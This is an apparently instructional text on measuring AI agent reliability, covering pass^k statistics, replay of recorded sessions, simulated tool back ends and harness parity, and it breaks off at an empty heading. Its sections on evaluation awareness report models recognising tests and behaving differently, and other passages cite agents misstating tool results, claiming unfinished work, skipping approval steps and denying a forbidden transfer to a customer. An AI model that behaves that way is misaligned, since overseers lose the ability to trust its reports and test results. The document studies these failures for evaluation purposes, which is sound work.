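An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified by running each of twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks. Each configuration's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next word, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, after which the agent tried different solutions.

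*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k to measure steadiness in work such as customer service. If the agent attempts each task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take a task that the refund agent passed in four runs out of five. For k = 1, the estimate is 4/5 = 0.8. For k = 3, there are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.4.

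Cubing 0.8 would give 0.51. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut is too high on average, because a chance increase in c/n raises the cube more than an equal decrease lowers it. The correct estimate is right on average but still rough for a single task with five runs.

An agent with a true success rate of 90% on every task passes eight independent runs in a row (pass^8) with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the agent instead always passes half the tasks and passes the other half 80% of the time, its average success rate is still 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%. The evaluator therefore has to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results.

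Agents differ widely in how much their scores fall when they must succeed on all k runs of a task (pass^k). In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 fell from 66.5% on single runs to 47.5% for pass^20, while Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%, widening the gap between them from about 9 points to about 30. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent's score fell from 34.4% to 15.5% with k at only 5.

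Pass^20 can be useful even though few customers send the same request twenty times, because a shop receives the same kind of request again and again. Pass^k helps the shop find the kinds of request the agent can handle without a person checking each one. The right k depends on how many similar cases the agent would handle before anyone noticed a fault.

### Why five runs are not five tasks

Claude Opus 5 passed 20 runs in a row 47.5% of the time. If it had the same 66.5% chance of passing each of the 507 tasks, that figure would be about 0.03%, so its successes must be concentrated on tasks that it passes almost every time. Once it has passed such a task five times, the evaluator learns very little about the other tasks from a sixth pass.

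Milletarì and Kundu put this into a formula. Suppose the evaluator draws M tasks at random and runs each n times. The variance of the average pass rate is then

(v + q/n) / M,

where v is the variance of the true success rate from task to task, and q is the average over tasks of p(1 − p), the run-to-run variance for a task with success rate p. More runs shrink only the q part. More tasks shrink both.

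In the worked example, 20 simulated tasks with 20 runs each gave a pass rate of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

The refund agent's 80% has a similar problem. For now, we treat its 200 tasks as a simple random draw. If the agent passes each task with probability 0.8, v is zero, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the 95% margin is about 2.5 points either way. If it always passes 160 tasks and always fails the other 40, q is zero, the standard error is 2.8 points, and the margin is about 5.5 points. The formula for correlated graders applies here too. Five runs with correlation ρ give as much information as 5 / (1 + 4ρ) independent ones, where ρ = v / (v + q). At ρ = 0.5, the shop's 1,000 runs give as much information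 about the average as 333 independent runs.

Tasks can also be related. If the evaluator made the 200 tasks from 40 templates, the agent may fail all five tasks from a template that confuses it, so the number of independent cases is closer to 40. The evaluator can estimate the margin as Li and colleagues do, by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random from the test set, each with all its runs, and recording how much the average changes. If the tasks come from templates, the evaluator would draw whole templates instead. Resampling does not correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

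### When nothing harmful happens

If none of the 1,000 runs sent money to the wrong customer, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn against concluding from this that the agent never makes that mistake. There is a simple way to find out what the result does support.

Let p be the chance of a harmful event in one run. The chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance:

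(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 independent runs, the bound is 0.3%. But if a given task either always or never triggers the mistake, its five runs count as one, so n is 200 and the bound is 1.5%. The refund agent's true bound lies between the two, or between 30 and 150 misdirected refunds in 10,000 requests.

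The evaluator can quote a bound of 1.5% unless it has good evidence that the mistake occurs at random. For the 50 costly cases alone, the cautious bound is 6%, even though none of them went wrong. A single harmful event in n cases would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. These bounds assume that the grader notices every harmful event, and they double if it misses half of them.

Counting harmful events can give a small upper bound on their rate only if the test is large. To support a bound of 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 independent tasks without a harmful event. How low the bound must be depends on the release gate.

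### More tasks or more runs

An evaluator with 1,000 runs can spread them over many tasks or repeat a few tasks many times. The table assumes that the pass rate is 80% and that half the variance comes from differences between tasks.

| Tasks × runs per task | Standard error of the pass rate | Upper bound if nothing harmful happens | Largest k for pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.3 points | 0.3% | 1 |
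| 500 × 2 | 1.5 points | 0.3% to 0.6% | 2 |
| 200 × 5 | 2.2 points | 0.3% to 1.5% | 5 |
| 50 × 20 | 4.1 points | 0.3% to 6% | 20 |

For the average and for rare harm, more tasks are always better at the same number of runs. But someone has to write and check each task, while another run costs only computing time. If a task costs a and a run costs b, the most precise average for a given budget comes from

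n = √((a/b) × (q/v))

runs per task. At €50 for a task and €2 for a run, with q equal to v, that is five runs. If tasks get cheaper to write, the evaluator should use more of them and repeat each one less. If the agent's results vary mostly from run to run, it should repeat more.

Studies in this field use five to twenty runs per task. Bjarnason and colleagues advise choosing the smallest difference that would matter, then calculating how many runs are needed to detect it. For the shop, this means deciding whether the difference between 80% and 82% matters before paying for a test that could detect it.

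Comparing two versions of an agent is easier if both attempt the same tasks, since a hard task is usually hard for both. Milletarì and Kundu compare a model before and after further training on 104 banking-support tasks. The pass rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. The 14.5-point gain had a standard error of 1.2 points, which is probably too small to apply to other banking tasks, because run-to-run noise alone would produce about that much error at 20 runs per task. The results do support the claim that the new version is better on these 104 tasks.

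Repeated runs also show where a new version has become worse. The retrained model did better on 69 of the banking tasks and worse on 28, and 46 of these changes were too large to explain easily by chance. With one run per task, the shop could see that an update had raised the average but would have little idea which requests the old agent handled better.

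## Replaying recorded sessions with the new agent

The refund agent's 200 held-out tasks come from real requests, but someone has rewritten each one and decided how a simulated customer will behave. Replay skips most of that work. The evaluator stops a recorded session just after a customer message and has the new agent reply in place of whoever replied at the time. The customer's typing errors and half-answers stay in. Each replay also takes few enough resources that the evaluator can run thousands, which helps find rare but harmful mistakes.

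The most detailed evidence on replay comes from a developer testing its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. OpenAI chose the conversations, ran the models and supplied the graders, and outsiders cannot repeat the study because the conversations are private. The study does report several results that count against the method.

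### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Let the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
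4. Fix the list of categories and a grader prompt for each, then count how often each misbehaviour occurs. The rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

Let r(X→Y) be the rate of some misbehaviour when model X answers in conversations recorded with model Y, and r(X) the rate once X is in use. The forecast is that r(X→Y) will be close to r(X). Locking the graders in step 4 keeps the developer from changing the definition of misbehaviour after seeing r(X).

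The candidate writes only one reply per conversation, so the test never shows how the user would react to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. It may do so for the refund agent, which can ask for a photo of the kettle in one message and pay the refund in the next.

Where the session is cut also affects what the replay tests. If the new agent takes over after a member of staff has established that only the kettle is broken, it has less opportunity to refund the mugs by mistake. Cutting the same session at the customer's first message as well would better test whether the agent makes that mistake.

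The rates are also per reply, not per conversation. If an agent falsely claims to have finished a task in 0.26% of its replies, a customer who gets four replies has about a 1% chance of reading such a claim, assuming the replies are independent.

The shop has no earlier agent, so its recordings are chats between customers and staff. The refunds that staff paid serve as a rough answer key. The evaluator can compare them with the agent's refunds and read the cases where they differ, though sometimes the staff member will be wrong. When the developer later delivers an update, the shop can replay sessions recorded with the old agent, which is closer to what OpenAI did.

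### How the forecasts compared with real traffic

The conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026 and cover GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, the coding agent Codex, and chats with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to false statements about tools, and used GPT-5 as the grader. They compared their forecasts with two others. One came from OpenAI's existing test of hard prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release.

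The hard prompts cover only nine categories of disallowed content. Across the three model changes, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Replay's lead therefore comes partly from one test that no longer detected any failures, although that is a real weakness in a test that a company uses for release decisions.

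A baseline that assumed no change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were better than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but not overall. The table shows rates for five categories that matter for agents, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
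| Claiming to have done work it has not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while posing as searching | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay did best on the first row, predicting the new rate of false statements about tools almost exactly even though that rate had tripled. Its worst forecast, in the last row, was 21 times too low, and the last release's figure would have been a much better guess.

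The overall verdict depends on the scoring rule. If a misbehaviour occurs in K of N replies, a forecast p scores

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. Common misbehaviours dominate the total because K is large for them. Without the third row, replay would have come out ahead, but removing a method's biggest loss after seeing the results is no way to judge it. The researchers had also registered last release's rate for that row as 74 when it was 267.7. The error made the rival look worse, and correcting it turned a small lead for replay into a small deficit. Neither difference was statistically significant.

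Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 others. Evaluators can't use this pattern directly, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change. A forecast far from the current rate is best treated as a reason to read the replies it is based on.

The timing of the forecasts also calls for some caution. OpenAI registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced it on 20 April after improving the test environment. The model was in use by then, though according to the study nobody on the team had looked at the real rates. Replay's forecasts were more accurate than the estimates from hard prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues decline to call this confirmation because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt method after seeing the outcomes.

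Across all the releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). That is accurate enough for many decisions. A forecast with that error would distinguish a refund agent that overpays once in 1,000 replies from one that overpays once in 100, but not a rate of 1.0% from one of 1.3%.

The search for unlisted misbehaviour has had only one real test, which was done in hindsight on a fairly common behaviour. The browser trick in the last row of the table first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit, applied later to a simulated release, would have found it. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The shop has far fewer recordings, so it will only be able to measure much more common behaviours.

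### Error from the environment and from older conversations

A forecast can miss because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the recordings. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 in its own conversations after the release. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

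The first bracket measures the effect of using older conversations, since the model and test environment stay the same. The second measures the effect of the test environment, since only the environment differs and the conversations come from the same period. These effects can partly offset each other, which makes the method look better than it is. For example, if the environment halves a rate and the older conversations raise it by 60%, the forecast is only 20% too low.

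The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The environment therefore accounts for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error. The researchers suspect they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. They have not yet shown that the fix removes the large errors.

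The age of the recordings mattered less but still needs attention. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI changed its system prompts during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay. For a shop, that advice conflicts with the need to cover returns after Christmas, so the evaluator could replay both periods and report them separately.

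An evaluator can check the environment before the release by replaying the current agent in its own recorded sessions. The agent's real error rates are already known, so a large gap between them and its error rates in replay suggests a problem with the environment. The shop can't run this check for its first agent, because the earlier sessions were handled by staff, who can't be replayed, but it can run it for every update.

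### Tool results that no longer fit

In a chat without tools, the recording contains everything the model needs for its next reply. An agent also needs tool results, and the recorded results apply only as long as the new agent makes the same calls as the original one.

Suppose the staff member in the kettle case read the order, looked up the returns rules and refunded €40. The new agent also reads the order, and the replay returns the recorded result. Then the agent calls the refund tool with €65, and the recording has no result for that call. If the replay returns the old confirmation, the agent may tell the customer that €65 is on its way while the record shows €40. The evaluator also can't tell whether the real tool would have refused the amount, and every later step depends on that.

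One solution is to compare only what the agents conclude from the same evidence. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay in which a new model receives the exact tool results from a past investigation, and a report compares its observations, inferences and final verdict with the old ones. This method is inexpensive to run and touches no live system. It suits work that involves only reading and judging, but it can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

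Repeating the session on the live systems has the opposite problem. The order has changed since then (the customer has her €40), and an untested agent could pay out real money. OpenAI's researchers therefore had a second language model invent the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions recorded by OpenAI's own employees, in which an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and gave the simulating model four aids:

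- The original session. A call that also appears there can get its recorded result, and a similar call a plausible variation. Failures in the original, such as a brief loss of connection, can recur too. This aid loses value as the new agent moves away from the old path.
- The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulating model can run many of the agent's commands there and return the true output.
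- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions, which shows what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that it can look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the model would pick the simulated one in 50% of pairs. It did so in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own, and the benefits added up.

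The result is impressive, especially since GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated runs and GPT-5.4 the real ones, so the two could also have differed in style. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so the two roles may share blind spots, and the researchers had adjusted the prompts for both over eight rounds. More importantly, a believable result can still be wrong, because a simulated refund tool looks equally real whether it accepts or rejects a €65 refund.

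Comparing the agent's behaviour is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the error bars. For GPT-5.5, the study forecasts more misbehaviour in most categories but does not compare the forecast with real use, so the full method, from forecast to check, has not yet been shown to work for agents. OpenAI uses the method despite this gap. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's summary of that model's system card, describes a simulation across more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

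Ordinary code can also simulate a tool. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tests such simulators against 50 recorded calls to the office software Lark, half of which succeeded and half of which failed. For a fair comparison, the researchers first had to reconstruct the system's state as it was before each call, because a simulator that lacks a particular user will return an error even if its logic is correct. A simpler simulator returned generic error messages where the real service returned specific codes, so an agent that relies on those codes to recover would behave differently with the simulator.

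The refund agent is much easier to replay than a coding agent. It works only with orders, returns rules, refunds and cases handed to staff, and the evaluator can restore all of these in a test database to their state at the cut. A test copy of the refund tool then responds to the €65 call. The evaluator also has to set the clock back. The kettle arrived six days before the complaint, but if the replay uses today's date, the 30 days may have passed, and an agent that correctly refuses the refund will appear to have failed.

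### Whether the agent recognises a test

Replayed sessions also look less like a test to the agent than hand-written tests do. Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition that someone is testing it. If the agent behaves better, or just differently, when it recognises a test, the results are a less reliable guide to its behaviour in use.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2. One copy produced the runs, and a second copy classified each finished run as real use or a test. The second copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The conventional tests included coding benchmarks, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. They were usually recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". In most of the real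 conversations that the second copy mislabelled, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

For replayed conversations, the figure was 5.1%, about the same as for real ones. The similarity is not very surprising, because everything in a replayed conversation except the last reply is real. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

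Those replays came from ChatGPT, where most conversations look nothing like a benchmark. Agents' real work may be harder to tell apart from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 746 recordings, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, including many coding sessions. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest in that family. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so current agents may well be better at recognizing tests.

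In a smaller experiment with six models and only real coding sessions, the average answer was about halfway between "real" and "test". The 5.38% from ChatGPT therefore can't be used to predict how a model would classify real agent work. If half of an agent's real work looks like a test to it, its inability to tell tests from real work may mean that it suspects a test in both cases.

Regenerating the end of a recording does not remove the traces of whoever wrote the rest. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the model that had produced a recording accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. When they replaced the last one to nine messages with new ones from another model, the share stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%. None of these replays had working tools, so the experiment does not cover a replay with simulated tool results. The finding raises the question of whether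 a conversation started by a human employee would seem odd to the refund agent that has to finish it.

Some clues that an agent is being tested are easy to avoid. One business task in the benchmark included a note that the final message would also be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the note as proof that they were being tested, while GPT-5.4 did not. The shop's evaluator can remove such notes, use ordinary customer names and run the agent in its production harness.

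A realistic harness helps only a little with the strongest models, though. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied audits in which one model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the tools. They asked the audited model to compare a transcript of an audit with one of a real session and choose the more realistic. Running coding audits inside a real coding harness raised how often the model chose the audit from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

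Tool failures can also make an agent suspect that it is being tested. According to a comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and this seems to happen in real use as well. An evaluator who makes tools fail on purpose can expect more such remarks, but they do not prove that the agent has recognized the test.

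### Recognising a test and behaving differently

A detector that labels 99% of test runs correctly shows that a model can recognize a test when asked to look for one, but not that the agent noticed while it was working. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes this point about all measurements that rely on asking the model. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat what a model says unprompted as a lower bound on its awareness, and what it can detect when asked as probably close to an upper bound. For GPT-5.2 on alignment tests, the lower bound is roughly 1% to 27% and the upper bound roughly 99% to 100%, a gap too wide to show how often the model notices a test without being asked.

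An agent may notice that it is being tested without acting on that knowledge. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research reporting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

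The experiments reviewed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) give conflicting results on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on the models' behaviour on benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models take covert actions less often, so some of the improvement they had measured after safety training may have come from models recognising the test. The experiments used different models and measured different behaviours, which could explain the conflicting results. When awareness had an effect, it usually made the model look safer than it was.

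More realistic tests can also change the results for reasons other than a model's awareness of being tested. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, Claude Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed and skipped approval steps, while GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour. These changes can't be attributed to the models mistaking the audits for real use, because the realistic audits were also longer and more gradual, which gave the models more room to misreport their work and less provocation to do something drastic.

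Whether an agent suspects a test matters more for some behaviours than for others. An agent that refunds €65 because it misread the order will probably do so either way. But if an agent has learned to claim success when no one checks, a clean result in an obvious test is weak evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

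The shop's evaluator can compare how often the agent overpays in the held-out tasks and in replayed sessions with similar requests. If the rates are 1% and 4%, someone should find out why before the release. The agent may have recognized the held-out tasks as tests, or there may be an error in the replay.

### Public chats as a substitute

The shop can give the evaluator its own recordings, but an outside researcher who wants to test a new general-purpose model usually has no access to the developer's traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models.

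Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate but still useful. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat can therefore show roughly which problems are common and which are rare, but forecasts from it often rank two similar models wrongly.

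Outside evaluators also tend to lack access to the model's reasoning, which the graders normally read. Hiding it raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which was not a statistically significant difference. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post that covers more models, found that the loss of accuracy was uneven. For concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as settled, hiding the reasoning made the error about three times as large.

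Public chats also let evaluators compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published ranking based on invented audit scenarios, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this agreement means that WildChat reveals serious risks or that both rankings mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. They add that GPT-5.4 may be lenient towards other OpenAI models, although a second judge, also from OpenAI, ranked the models in nearly the same order.

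WildChat is a poor substitute for recorded agent sessions. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Six of the tracked categories are closest to agents' work, including false statements about tools and claims of unfinished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in these six as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the much smaller averages in the same post, and a few extreme ratios may be responsible, so the finding that errors are larger in these categories is more trustworthy than the figure itself.

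Even these figures come from ChatGPT, where agent-like sessions are much rarer than in Codex. Nobody at OpenAI compared WildChat forecasts with the real behaviour of an agent that works mainly through tools. Public recordings of agents exist, and EvalDetectBench uses coding sessions that users donated, but a forecast from them would need the same check against private traffic. Only a developer or a customer like the shop can provide that traffic.

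## Running whole tasks with live, staged or simulated tools

In a whole task, the refund agent starts with a single customer message and the rest depends on what it does, whereas in a replay most of what happens comes from the recording. If the agent looks up order 1182, a back end has to list the kettle and the mugs. If it tries to pay €65, the back end has to accept or refuse the payment, and the order should show any refund the next time the agent reads it. The back end can be the shop's real software, a copy of it, a program that imitates it, or a language model that makes up believable results.

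### Choosing a back end

In the table, "repeatable" means that the back end returns the same results whenever an agent makes the same calls from the same starting point. The agent may still make different calls from one run to the next.

| Back end | What it tests | What it leaves untested | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live services | The agent with real data, errors, rate limits and delays | Actions too harmful to try for real | No, because data and load change |
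| Live services, reading only | Finding and using current information | Payments and other changes, and what the agent does after them | Only while the data stays the same |
| Staging copy | The real software, with its refusals, stored data and side effects | Production load and outside partners | Nearly, if each run starts from the same data and date |
| Deterministic mock (a program with fixed rules) | What the agent tries to do | Anything the programmer left out | Yes |
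| Model that invents results | Conversation and choice of tools in very many situations | The real software's rules, stored data, delays and side effects | No, unless it saves and reuses results |

Live services expose agents to problems that evaluators don't have to script. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks with 220 tools from 36 real servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call tools. They impose real rate limits, split long results into pages and sometimes return temporary errors. The best model passed 82.2% of the tasks. An automated diagnosis of about 6,900 failures attributed 10% to poor recovery from a tool error and 63% to faults such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct result. Many of those faults would probably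 have appeared with simulated tools too.

To make runs comparable, Bandi and colleagues use a fixed version of each server, restart the servers between evaluations and restrict network access to approved addresses. The data behind the servers can still change, so the same web search may return different results a month later.

The shop can't let an untested agent pay real customers in 1,000 runs, but it can keep the tool that looks up its returns rules live, since that tool only reads data. Combining live order lookups with simulated refunds is riskier. If the agent refunds €40 through the simulated tool and then checks the real order, it will see no refund and may pay again. The evaluator would then record a double payment that the test caused.

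A staging copy avoids this problem but takes more work to build. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) packages 527 tools from 70 servers so that every run has the same setup. It excludes servers that require access keys, and a company's order and payment systems nearly always require them. The shop would have to copy its own order system, fill it with invented orders and connect it to its payment provider's test mode.

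With only four tools to simulate, the evaluator could also write a mock. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) built a simulated bank where the date is always 26 October 2026. Its 13 tools for making changes always succeed, so if an agent orders a forbidden transfer, the transfer goes through and the scoring program counts a violation. This measures the agent's own judgement well, but it doesn't predict how much money a real bank would lose, because other controls might stop the transfer.

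### A bank's tests with invented tool results

Nubank, a digital bank, uses simulated tool results to screen new versions of a customer-support agent before customers use them. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Screen Before You Serve*. They work at Nubank and at Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, the simulator used in the screening, so they have an interest in its success.

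The agent under test receives the live tool schemas and chooses which tools to call and in what order. Snowglobe has already used the tool definitions to work out how the tools relate to one another. For each conversation, it creates a customer with some personal data and a plan for how that data should change. When the agent calls a tool that stores or changes data, Snowglobe intercepts the call, and the model playing the customer writes a result that fits the schema and is consistent with earlier results. If the agent looks up the same card twice, for example, the card's status must not change unless something happened in between. Tools that only read data, such as a help-page search, may stay live.

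The screen caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the software for recognising tool calls in the model's output. It also showed that a candidate replacement model failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model in use. The developers revised that model's prompt and then tested it on real customers. The share of sessions resolved without a request for human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in customer satisfaction. But Alcobaça and colleagues report live tests only for versions they had selected with the simulator's help, so nobody knows how many good versions it would reject.

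They also compared simulated and real conversations for four versions already in use. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The study calls this a high correlation, but a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. A simpler simulator, in which one model played the customer and another invented the tool results, ranked the version that was best in production as the worst. Two simulators that both invent their results can therefore lead to opposite decisions, so an evaluator should check a simulator against real outcomes before relying on it.

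The simulated customers also write too much, with a median of 111 words over a whole conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. An agent that gets so much information has less need to ask questions, and might do worse with a real customer who writes only "the thing I ordered is broken".

Alcobaça and colleagues say that their method leaves backend behaviour, latency, persistent state and side effects untested. It could therefore miss some expensive mistakes by the refund agent. If the agent calls the refund tool twice, the test may not show whether the customer would receive €80 or whether the shop's software would email a second confirmation.

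### Grading without a database

A benchmark from Dialpad, which sells customer-support software, uses invented tool results on a larger scale. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, took the schemas of 281 tools from the company's production catalogue and had a language model supply the results. They rejected live tools because these had rate limits, could change real customer data and often lacked isolated test systems. Their tool layer can simulate failures on request and saves results for reuse.

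The 500 scenarios derive from about 350,000 real support transcripts. A rule-based checker tested whether the agent called every required tool, recovered from any call to a tool it didn't have, and ended the conversation. GPT-5.4 passed these checks in 90.6% of scenarios. Five language models that also judged whether it resolved the request and followed the rules passed it in only 33.8% to 58.6%. Ministral-8B, a small model, passed the rule-based checks in 86.8% of scenarios and the language models' evaluation in an average of 10.8%.

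The checker never compared a final database with the correct one, so the result depended on judges who disagreed with one another. Huyut detected violations without a judge because the simulated bank recorded every action. In an exploratory analysis, the agent took a forbidden action and then denied it to the customer in 26% of violations. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. A staging copy or a well-checked mock is therefore better for the 1,000 runs that decide the refund agent's release. Invented results suit earlier rounds, when the developer wants to try many versions quickly.

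### Harness parity

The agent's results also depend on its harness. Harness parity means testing the agent with the same prompts, tool schemas, permissions, retry rules and context handling that it will have after release. Each of these can change what a fixed policy does:

- **Prompts and schemas** determine what the policy knows. If the shop's agent has to search for the returns rules after release, the evaluator shouldn't paste them into the prompt.
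- **Permissions** determine which mistakes are possible. A test account with no payment limit allows refunds that the production system would refuse.
- **Retry rules** determine what happens after a failed call, including how the policy learns about it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, restated failed calls in a new user message with a sentence of advice. This raised success on visible errors in one benchmark by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Another benchmark showed no measurable gain.
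- **Context handling** determines what the policy still sees late in a long run. One harness cuts or summarises old messages, while another stops when the conversation no longer fits.

Bandi and colleagues gave all 20 models the same prompts and no special retry rules, which is fair for a benchmark that ranks models. A release test evaluates one agent, so it should use that agent's own harness, even if the harness suits the policy unusually well or badly.

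### How much a change of harness matters

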